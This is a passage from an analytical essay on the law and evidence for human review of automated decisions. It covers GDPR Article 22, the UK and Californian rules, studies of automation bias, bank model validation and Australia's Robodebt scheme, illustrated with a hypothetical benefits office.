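The courier in Berlin does have an older right under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 lets people refuse to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing one's income overnight would very probably qualify.

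An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, as it might for a benefits office, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The Platform Work Directive is stricter and allows no exceptions to its rule that a human must make any decision to close an account.

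Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid it by involving a person in the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement to be little more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score on which lenders relied heavily. By the same reasoning, the word "Refuse" on a caseworker's screen in Dublin might count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always followed it.

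Article 22 doesn't describe the human who intervenes. Europe's data protection authorities have said in guidance that this person should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the AI Act later adopted similar wording. But the GDPR doesn't specify how many such people an organisation must employ, or protect them from their managers.

### The UK's replacement

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect in February 2026. Previously, an organisation could automate a significant decision only under one of the three exceptions. Now it generally can, as long as it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply if the decision relies on particularly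 sensitive information, such as a claimant's health.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers may make regulations about what that means. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants them to use this power. For now the best guide is the ICO's draft guidance, under which occasional spot checks don't count as meaningful involvement. To keep its decisions outside the rules on automation, the benefits office would need caseworkers who really examined each claim.

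If the benefits office were back in Britain, it could pay for meaningful review of all 2,000 claims, or it could let the software decide and provide a human only for people who object, which is much cheaper. Suppose the wages fault affects 30 people each day, three of them ask for human intervention, and the reviewer corrects all three decisions. The office has respected everyone's rights, but the other 27 eligible people still have no money. The new articles don't expressly require the reviewer to ask why three such similar cases arrived on the same afternoon, though data protection law also contains a general duty to keep personal data accurate.

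British benefits law has a much older rule that is close to the idea of an AI officer. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. But the section doesn't say what the official must know or do, or when they must stop the computer, and probably few claimants have ever learned the official's name. This suggests that making someone responsible achieves little unless the law also spells out their duties.

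### California

California adopted a law in September 2026 against dismissals decided by AI alone. Such a rule prevents the most obvious abuse, in which software fires someone and no manager reads the file. It would do less about a warehouse manager who signs a list of 12 names from the software every Monday. Its effect there depends largely on what the manager must do before signing, a problem the Dutch judges also faced with Uber's reviewers.

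It is unclear whether the Californian rule would protect the courier. Since a 2020 ballot measure, California has treated most app-based drivers and couriers as independent contractors, who can lose all their work without being "dismissed" in the usual sense. The Platform Work Directive avoids this problem by explicitly covering the restriction, suspension or closure of an account. The Californian rule would not help a benefits claimant at all, since nobody employs her.

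### Nobody has to appoint an officer

The AI Act refers to "natural persons" to whom the deployer assigns oversight, and the Platform Work Directive refers to "persons charged" with it. Even a data protection officer advises and monitors but doesn't override decisions. An organisation could comply with all of these laws without giving any one person responsibility for its use of AI.

This may be sensible. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight may often need to be spread across several people and levels, as in their hospital example. One of those people might be a compliance officer who checks that the frontline staff and the developers are talking to each other. That job looks much like an AI officer's, except that the compliance officer wouldn't override decisions.

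The laws also differ in the staffing they require. Article 22 and its British replacement require someone to be available when a person objects, so an organisation can comply with a small team that waits for complaints. The Platform Work Directive requires a company to look for problems and to employ "sufficient" people to do so, but it doesn't set a number. For a company with 10,000 couriers, that could mean two overseers or 40, and regulators and courts haven't yet had time to decide.

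The delivery company could therefore meet its obligations with trained reviewers, a contact desk and a consultant's evaluation every two years. One reviewer might reopen the account of the courier who had waited outside the slow kitchen, and a second reviewer might reopen another courier's account for the same reason the next week. Unless the company assigned someone to compare their cases, it might not discover until the next evaluation that the software couldn't distinguish waiting from idling.

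## When does human override make decisions better?

Anyone who can override an AI system can also override it when it is right. A false override replaces a correct AI output with a wrong human decision. Human review reduces mistakes only if reviewers correct the AI's mistakes more often than they make false overrides, and in many experiments they don't.

Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Let d be the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output, and f the chance that the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong decision. After the review, the AI errors that nobody corrected make up e(1 − d) of all cases, and the false overrides make up (1 − e)f. So:

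Final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without any review, the error rate would simply be e. Review therefore helps only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the software at the benefits office gets 5% of its 2,000 daily recommendations wrong, and the caseworkers correct 40% of the wrong ones but wrongly override 3% of the correct ones. They fix 40 of the 100 errors and add 57 new ones, so the office ends the day with 117 mistakes, an error rate of 5.85%. The caseworkers leave 97% of the good recommendations alone, but there are 19 good recommendations for every bad one, so overriding even 3% of them adds more errors than the caseworkers fix. If the software were wrong 20% of the time, the same caseworkers would fix 160 errors and add 48, and the error rate would fall to 14.4%.

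For these caseworkers, the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 7%, which is f divided by (d + f). To break even at an AI error rate of e, reviewers need to be at least (1 − e)/e times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. That is 4 times as likely when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, 19 times at 5%, and 99 times at 1%. Telling staff to be more sceptical may not help, because they will probably reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones.

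If the wages fault, which affects 30 claims a day, were the software's only fault, its other 1,970 recommendations would be correct. Caseworkers who caught all 30 errors would still do more harm than good if they wrongly overrode more than 30 of the correct recommendations.

Whether override helps depends on the error rate among the cases people review. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 recommendations are refusals, and these include 60 of the 100 errors. If the caseworkers review only the refusals, they will fix 24 errors and add about four, which reduces the day's total to 80. If they reviewed all 2,000 recommendations with the same skill, the total would rise to 117.

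### Some mistakes are worse than others

So far we've counted every mistake equally, but a family that wrongly loses its rent money suffers more than the office does when it pays a claim it should have refused. Let H be the average harm that a correction prevents and K the average harm that a false override causes. Review is then worthwhile, leaving aside what it costs, if:

e × d × H > (1 − e) × f × K

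At the 5% error rate, the caseworkers make 40 corrections and 57 false overrides. Review is worth having if a correction prevents more than about 1.4 times the harm a false override causes. If most corrections restore a wrongly refused payment, and most false overrides only make somebody send another payslip, the office should keep the review even though it increases the total number of mistakes.

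The same reasoning can count against review. Caseworkers who worry about fraud might fix errors that cost the office £20 while refusing people who need the money. An office could let any caseworker turn a refusal into a payment but require a second signature for the reverse. To set this rule sensibly, somebody has to decide how bad each mistake is, and a manager with a target for reducing fraud will probably disagree with a welfare adviser.

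LOTI points out that residents may prefer a human decision even if it is worse and costs more, and that they can hold a person accountable in a way they can't with a language model. But it also worries about what the legal and policy scholar Ben Green called "a false sense of security", in which organisations adopt riskier systems because they believe a human will catch the errors.

### What happens when people see the AI's answer

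*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people with food stamps and other benefits, and gave each 45 hard multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw suggestions that supposedly came from a chatbot. The researchers had written these suggestions in advance, so they could set their accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

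*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer to each question with its cited sources, and could change their own answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also compared people's answers before and after they interacted with a language model.

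| Experiment | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues, weak chatbots | 53–73% | 49% | 57.1% |
| Gosciak and colleagues, medium chatbots | 80–93% | 49% | 73.2% |
| Gosciak and colleagues, strong chatbots | 96–100% | 49% | 76.3% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 87.5% (calculated from their counts) | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| *Confirmation bias* | 75% | 55% | 71% |

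In every row, people did better with the AI than without it, but except with the weak chatbots, they did worse than the AI alone. If the benefits office would otherwise have its caseworkers decide alone, adding the AI looks like an improvement. If the software already makes recommendations and the office is considering whether to add a reviewer, the comparison with the AI alone matters more.

The strong chatbots gave at most two wrong suggestions in 45, yet the caseworkers got nearly a quarter of the questions wrong, so they must have rejected correct advice on roughly a fifth of them. On the hardest questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored 65%, so all their mistakes there were false overrides. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". As a group, the caseworkers also trusted bad advice too much, and a wrong suggestion on an easy question cut their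 accuracy by two-thirds.

These results probably understate what the staff of a benefits office could do. The caseworkers in Los Angeles advise on a dozen or more programmes, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. A government caseworker who handles one benefit all day, with the claimant's file open, should be better at recognising a wrong answer.

Chanda and colleagues report enough detail to calculate all three quantities in the formula. The model was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, so e was 12.5%. The physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those 92, so d was about 34%. Of the 644 decisions in which the model was right, the physicians' final answer was wrong in 67, so f was about 10%. At those rates, the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 24%, nearly double the model's actual rate. Giving the physicians the final decision raised the error rate from 12.5% to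 17.4%.

In 61 of those 67 false overrides, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it after seeing the model's correct one. In the other six, the physician gave up a correct answer that the model agreed with. But the experiment used written questions, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient again or order a test.

Human review is harder to justify when the AI is more accurate. This experiment used Llama 4 Scout because a hospital could run it on its own computers. GPT-5 with the same search tool scored 93% on the larger set of questions that the experiment sampled from. If d and f stayed the same, review would raise the error rate from 7% to about 14%. Physicians might trust a better model more, which would lower f, but the caseworkers in Los Angeles did not trust the near-perfect chatbots enough to come close to matching their accuracy.

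Trials in which doctors use a language model for diagnosis show a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who had access to GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that access made no statistically significant difference to the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it first or for a second opinion. However, doctors working with the AI still didn't reliably beat the AI alone.

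*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining people and AI tended to help when people alone were better than the AI alone, and to hurt when the AI was better. Few of the experiments used today's language models, but the newer results fit the pattern.

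### Judges, hiring managers and child-protection staff

Field studies are useful because their subjects are doing their real jobs, often with information that no experimenter has given them. In a 2023 working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed a statistical method to account for the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides no better than random ones.

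The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so a ban on overrides would prevent their good decisions as well as the other judges' bad ones. Angelova and her colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to something dramatic in the case.

*Discretion in Hiring*, a 2018 article by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, covers 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Recruits stayed about 15% longer after the companies adopted the test. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often overrode the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. This suggests that the managers were not mostly spotting talent the test missed, though a long stay is only one sign of a good hire, and managers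 may have had other reasons for their choices.

The best case for override comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A tool shows them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault had caused it to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared these with the scores it should have shown. They reported that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

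The staff had not been warned about the fault, so they must have noticed that the score didn't fit the case. They could do this because they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records. The study shows that experienced people can tell some bad outputs from good ones during an ordinary working day, but it doesn't establish that every override was correct or that the overrides made the children safer.

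The wages fault is the same kind of error, because staff can check the software's figures against the payslips. If the software misjudged the risk of fraud from a pattern across 50,000 old claims, the payslips wouldn't help staff find the mistake.

### Why reviewers fail

Automation bias is the best-known cause. In the dermatology experiment, its strength depended on the model's citations. When a physician had the right answer and the model had the wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the cited sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 cases where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. But the results suggest a problem with asking software to justify its recommendations, since a caseworker may accept a refusal of benefits that cites a real regulation even if the regulation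 doesn't apply.

People can also follow a biased system without noticing a mistake. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. They had four minutes to choose three of five candidates, four of whom were about equally qualified. Without AI recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Previous experience of hiring or of using AI made no difference.

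The candidates were so similar that a participant lost little by following the AI's recommendation, and the result might have been weaker if the AI had preferred someone obviously worse. The similarity also made the bias hard to catch, because each choice was defensible by itself and the discrimination appeared only when the researchers counted the choices by race. The result matters because, in one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025).

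It is unclear whether time pressure causes automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, found the bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. It did seem to make the bias more severe, as hurried participants moved closer to the AI's wrong answer. Giving caseworkers more time may therefore make their mistakes smaller before it makes them less frequent.

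Rare errors make overriding difficult even for attentive people. In a randomised trial of an AI tool for reading lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counted 120 wrong outputs in 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 2.3%. The pathologists did harm by adopting the tool's mistake in only 12 observations, which is one of the more encouraging results on automation bias. But at that error rate, even a few false overrides can cancel the benefit of review. A reviewer who corrected 40% of the errors would fix 48, and 49 false overrides, less than 1% of the 5,144 correct outputs, would outweigh those corrections. The reviewer would also see more than 40 correct outputs for each wrong one, so they would have good reason to expect the next one to be right.

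Some reviewers know no more than the AI does. In *Confirmation bias*, people moved towards the language model's answer whether it was right or wrong, though they moved further when it was right. They had some ability to tell the difference, but their initial answers were only slightly better than chance, and they had little knowledge to check the model's answer against. A caseworker who sees only the word "Refuse" and a one-line summary is in a similar position, but one who can open the payslips or telephone the employer has a chance of finding out that the recommendation is wrong.

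Overriding an AI can also mean extra work and legal risk for the reviewer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it harmless, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Even a doctor who is fairly sure that the AI is wrong might therefore go along with it.

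### Would training, authority and better jobs fix this?

These experiments mostly tested people who had no preparation for the job. It is plausible that a trained officer with real authority and enough time would do much better, but the evidence that training helps is weaker than one might expect.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

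The physicians who received the clean recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial couldn't show whether training helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. But the course lasted 20 hours, which is more than many organisations would give their reviewers, and doctors who took it still scored lower when the recommendations were flawed.

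*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a different remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians again worked through six cases, and three of the AI recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating produced by three other language models, with a green, amber or red light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

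This is better evidence than the first trial provides, because the only planned difference between the groups was the warning. It also suggests that the lights worked because they gave the doctors new information about which recommendations to doubt, whereas general advice to be careful applies equally to good and bad ones. The result still calls for caution, because half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a reviewer would normally see, and the warnings came from models that might share ChatGPT's mistakes. In the benefits office, three more models that read the same wage records could all miscount the same two payments.

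Training aimed at a particular bias may help a little. In the hiring experiment, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link, for instance, a racial group with high or low status, before they screened the CVs. Those who took it first were 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. That is a useful effect for such a short exercise, but the test doesn't teach people to notice a biased algorithm, and the experiment didn't test whether the effect lasted.

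Job design might matter more than training. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with experience of marking student work 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers. They had about 15 seconds per answer, almost exactly the time an officer would have per claim when reviewing all 2,000 benefit claims in a day. Most of them started by marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They could not finish, and many found the task frustrating or felt useless. One said it wasn't efficient because "you still had to read everything".

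The markers then worked out better approaches. Some wanted to concentrate on answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, and others on students who would fail because of a wrong mark. One wanted to begin where the AI was least confident, because that was "where they need me most". Two of the four groups designed a screen with no button for accepting or rejecting each mark, to stop people from marking everything again. Another idea was to separate finding errors from fixing them.

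These proposals fit the arithmetic well. Picking out unusual answers means that a larger share of the reviewed cases will contain errors, and picking out students who might fail directs review to the most harmful mistakes. But confidence scores help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Software with the wages fault, for example, would add up the two payments correctly and could be very confident, wrongly, that the claimant earned too much. The workshops examined what the markers wanted and how they felt, but did not measure whether the new designs would catch more errors. They had 12 participants, aged 20 to 32 and nearly all students or doctoral researchers, so the proposals are good ideas that still need testing.

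A reviewer needs both the authority to override an algorithm and some reason to expect that their decisions will be better than the algorithm's. The Polish client advisers whose managers forbade overrides couldn't correct any mistakes. But authority also allows bad overrides. Judges have about as much authority and independence as anyone who works with an algorithm, yet most of those in the bail study did no better than chance when they overrode it.

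### What would a specialist add?

Faas and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who know the work the AI is doing, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. An AI officer would probably be an oversight expert. At the benefits office, such an officer would know things the caseworkers may not: that software can give a wrong answer with high confidence, that it may fail when wage records change format, and that an overall error rate of 5% can hide a 30% rate in one group of claimants.

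But the officer would probably be worse at deciding a particular claim. A caseworker with ten years' experience of benefits claims will see two wage payments in December and remember that many employers pay before Christmas. An AI specialist could look at the same payslips and conclude that the claimant had a second job. Moving case review from the caseworker to the specialist could easily lower d and raise f, particularly if training has made the specialist suspicious of everything the software produces.

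The specialist's knowledge is more useful for reviewing many cases together, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. An officer who collected the caseworkers' overrides might find that 20 from this week involved an early payday, and could then send all such claims to a person while the software was repaired. The officer could also check whether overrides were improving decisions, which few caseworkers could tell from their own files. Green would require public agencies to show that overrides improve decisions before relying on human oversight.

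To measure d, the office could take a random sample of claims and have experienced caseworkers decide each one again, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. The sample would have to be large, because with an error rate of 5%, 200 claims would contain only about ten AI errors. If the first caseworkers had corrected four of them, the true value of d could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 75%. Planting errors would produce more examples, as in the trials in which half the recommendations were wrong, but staff who see errors in half their claims may become more alert than on a normal day. The office would also have to make sure that no planted refusal reached a claimant.

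With enough data, the officer might find that a few caseworkers, like the best 10% of the judges, make excellent overrides while others do more harm than good. It would then make sense to send the difficult claims to the first group and find out what they check. The officer could do that analysis without being able to decide claims, but would still need experienced caseworkers to establish which decisions were right.

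## What could the officer do before a system is put into use?

Before launch, nobody has lost rent money because of the software, and the benefits office can still reject it without admitting a mistake. An AI officer might be an adviser, whose opinion the director is free to ignore, or a gatekeeper, who must approve the system before it handles real claims. The officer would do most of the same work in either role.

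### A deployment decision at the benefits office

The office has to begin by writing down what the system is for, in terms specific enough to test. "Comparing each claim with tax and wage records and recommending payment, refusal or a request for documents" meets that standard, while "screening claims" is too vague. The officer would add who could be harmed and how badly, such as an eligible person who misses the rent, and would ask a lawyer whether the method fits the benefit rules, including the rules on which month a wage payment belongs to. That legal check might expose the wages fault before anyone ran the software. Universal Credit had much the same problem with early paydays, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government's failure to fix it was irrational.

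The next step is to test the software on past claims. The original decisions may be wrong, so experienced caseworkers should decide these claims again. The claims should cover at least a year, because the wages fault wouldn't appear in a month when payday fell on a Wednesday. The officer also needs more than a single accuracy figure. If the wages fault were the only fault, the software would be right on 98.5% of claims, and the company could truthfully advertise that. But if it recommends 200 refusals a day and 30 are wrong, 15% of its refusals are mistakes.

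The office should then test whether its staff can catch those mistakes, since the experiments on reviewers give little reason to assume they can. It could give caseworkers 3,000 closed claims with the software's recommendations, including 300 known to be wrong. At ten minutes a claim, that is about a week's work for 12 people. If they corrected 120 of the 300, their true correction rate would probably lie between 34% and 46%, which is precise enough for planning. Another group would decide the same claims without the software, so that the office could compare the staff alone, the software alone and the two together.

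The officer could approve a system with limits. The software might be allowed to recommend payments but not refusals, or be barred from handling any claim with two wage payments in one month until the company fixes the fault. The office could start with 100 claims a day instead of 2,000. Limits like these give the officer something to offer a director who has already paid for the software and won't accept a refusal.

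The office should also decide in advance what would make it suspend the system, because later there will always be a reason to wait. For example, caseworkers might recheck 50 random refusals each evening, and the office might suspend automated refusals if five or more were wrong. If the software normally got 2% of its refusals wrong, chance alone would trigger this rule less than once a year. The wages fault would trigger it on about nine days out of ten. Sampling 50 of all 2,000 claims each evening would work much less well, because the sample would contain no affected claim on nearly half of all days.

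Suspending a system is only realistic if people can do its work by hand. If a caseworker can decide 20 claims a day without the software, an office that handles 2,000 claims a day needs 100 caseworkers. If it had cut its staff to 40, it would fall 1,200 claims behind every day the software was off, and those claimants would wait longer for their rent money. The director might never dare to suspend the system, even with the power to do so. The officer should therefore ask before launch how many caseworkers the office will keep.

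Finally, somebody has to accept the risk that remains. This should be the director, who controls the budget and will get the credit for shorter queues. The office should record the director's name, the test results, the officer's advice and a date for another review. A director who goes against the officer's advice should have to explain why in writing. That takes ten minutes, but few people would want to sign a statement that they approved a system knowing 15% of its refusals would be wrong.

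A gatekeeper could do all this and also block the system from being used. But refusing or delaying a good system does harm too. Suppose caseworkers get 8% of claims wrong on their own and 5% wrong with the software. Every 20 working days of delay would then cause 1,200 extra mistakes. A gatekeeper therefore needs a deadline. The office also has to decide whether the gatekeeper may waive the tests, as chief AI officers in US federal agencies can waive some safeguards.

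### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Few governments have asked agencies to test whether staff can oversee a system before it is launched. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, and found none that required such a test. Twenty of them restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

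Green argues that these policies give false assurance. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do the checking that the policies require. Policymakers assume they can, and so approve systems that they would not trust to run alone. The policies also shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had decided to use it.

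Green finds the same mistake in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But the scores can't improve sentences unless they change some of them. If an agency trusts an algorithm only when people override it often, Green advises improving the algorithm or no longer using it.

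His evidence on reviewers is good, although he acknowledges that the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many errors. The claim that oversight policies lead agencies to adopt worse systems is harder to prove. In Detroit and Wisconsin, people used human oversight as an excuse, but nobody knows how many agencies would have rejected a system if they couldn't have promised a human check.

Green would replace these policies with a two-stage process for high-stakes uses. In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the system. He would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement may make the results worse.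 People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In cases between these two, people should decide unless trials show that the algorithm helps them.

At the benefits office, this would probably split the system's tasks into two groups. Well-tested software could add up wages and compare the total with a limit, since that takes little discretion. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment requires much more judgment, so the office should not use software for it unless a trial shows a benefit.

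If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must also show that the oversight works. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public and then tests with the staff who would do the job. In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and can't use the system until the public or an elected body approves. His model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under the ordinance, the City Council discusses a department's report on a new surveillance technology at an open meeting and then accepts or rejects the plan. National agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, as US agencies do when they make regulations.

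Green doesn't propose an AI officer, and an agency could follow his process without one. But someone has to run the trials and check the report, and this would be a better job for an officer than the one in clause 4 of Lord Holmes's bill, because the elected body could read the officer's findings and refuse approval even if the director ignored them. The officer should check the report instead of writing it, because someone who has spent three months arguing for a system is badly placed to find fault with it. The officer also shouldn't be blamed for signing off a system because the director insisted. Green's objection to blaming frontline staff would apply equally in that case.

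### What banks mean by "effective challenge"

Banks already employ people to look for flaws in models before anyone relies on them. Guidance issued to US banks in 2011 said that the staff who control model risk should have the authority to restrict the use of a model. Three federal regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as withdrawn.

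The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. These experts need enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Validation, which assesses how reliable a model is and where it fails, generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Validators compare the model's outputs with what happened. Banks should also validate the models they buy, even when the seller won't show them the code.

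All of this would suit the benefits office, which also buys its software. SHERPA's ethics officer lacked one part of this, standing. However, the 2026 guidance no longer states expressly that control staff should have authority to restrict a model, and it emphasises the rigour of the review over the validators' place in the organisation. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 changes the model risk playbook* quotes a practitioner who draws the same conclusion and thinks outside validators are acceptable if they have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners. But a rigorous review won't help much if the validator's boss also owns the model and can ignore the findings.

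The guidance isn't binding either. Regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI and AI agents because those are new and changing quickly, so banks must work out many controls on agents themselves, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents.

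Validators can also yield to pressure from the people who want a system approved. In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers approved a new risk model for a unit with traders in London, although it ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. The model made the unit's trades look less risky, and the bank later lost about $6 billion on them. The bank's own report in 2013 found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the unit was pressing for the model.

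A bank has a financial reason to listen to its model validator, because a bad model can lose it money. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. At the benefits office, a wrong refusal saves money until someone appeals. An AI officer there would defend people whose losses don't appear in the office's accounts, and would need more formal power than a bank's validator to be as effective.

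### Would an adviser have stopped Robodebt?

Robodebt was an automated scheme, with no machine learning, that Australia used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It took the income that employers had reported to the tax office and, if the person supplied no better information, averaged it over the period of employment, often a whole year. But entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, her A$26,000 came to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden that amount each fortnight while she was on benefits.

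The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and in 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million. The steps for the benefits office would probably have exposed the problem. Staff had obtained payslips from employers in many earlier cases, so the department could have calculated those people's debts from their averaged incomes and compared the results with what they really owed.

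But officials had warnings even without a test. In December 2014, before Robodebt began, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Royal Commission into the scheme found in 2023 that the later proposal to Cabinet nevertheless said no new legislation was necessary. A compliance officer complained to senior managers in 2017. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft, and the scheme ran for more than another year.

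So another adviser without the power to stop the scheme would probably have made little difference. The lawyers had already done the adviser's job, and the caseworker had repeated much of it. A gatekeeper whose signature the department needed would have had a better chance of stopping the scheme, but might still have failed. The scheme was supposed to save more than A$1 billion, and officials who were willing to mislead Cabinet about the law might also have pressured a gatekeeper who worked for them.

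Publication might have helped as much as a veto. If the department had been required to attach the 2014 legal advice to its proposal, ministers would have known that the scheme might be illegal when they decided whether to approve it. Robodebt also shows a weakness in Green's second stage, because elected politicians approved the scheme on the basis of a misleading document. Democratic approval depends on the quality of the report that comes before it, so the officer should be able to send an opinion directly to the people who decide.

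At the benefits office, the officer's duties should cover any automated system that can stop someone's money. An officer responsible only for "AI" might have had no say over a scheme that divided one number by another. The US bank guidance has the same gap, as it excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software.

### When the AI acts by itself

An AI agent is software that plans and takes a series of actions to reach a goal, with some freedom to choose the steps. If the benefits office replaced its screening software with an agent, the agent might look up wage records, write to an employer, recalculate the award, update the file and make the payment. At 12 actions a claim, 2,000 claims a day would produce 24,000 actions. Approving them at ten seconds each would take 67 hours, which is full-time work for more than eight people, and ten seconds is too short to check an action properly.

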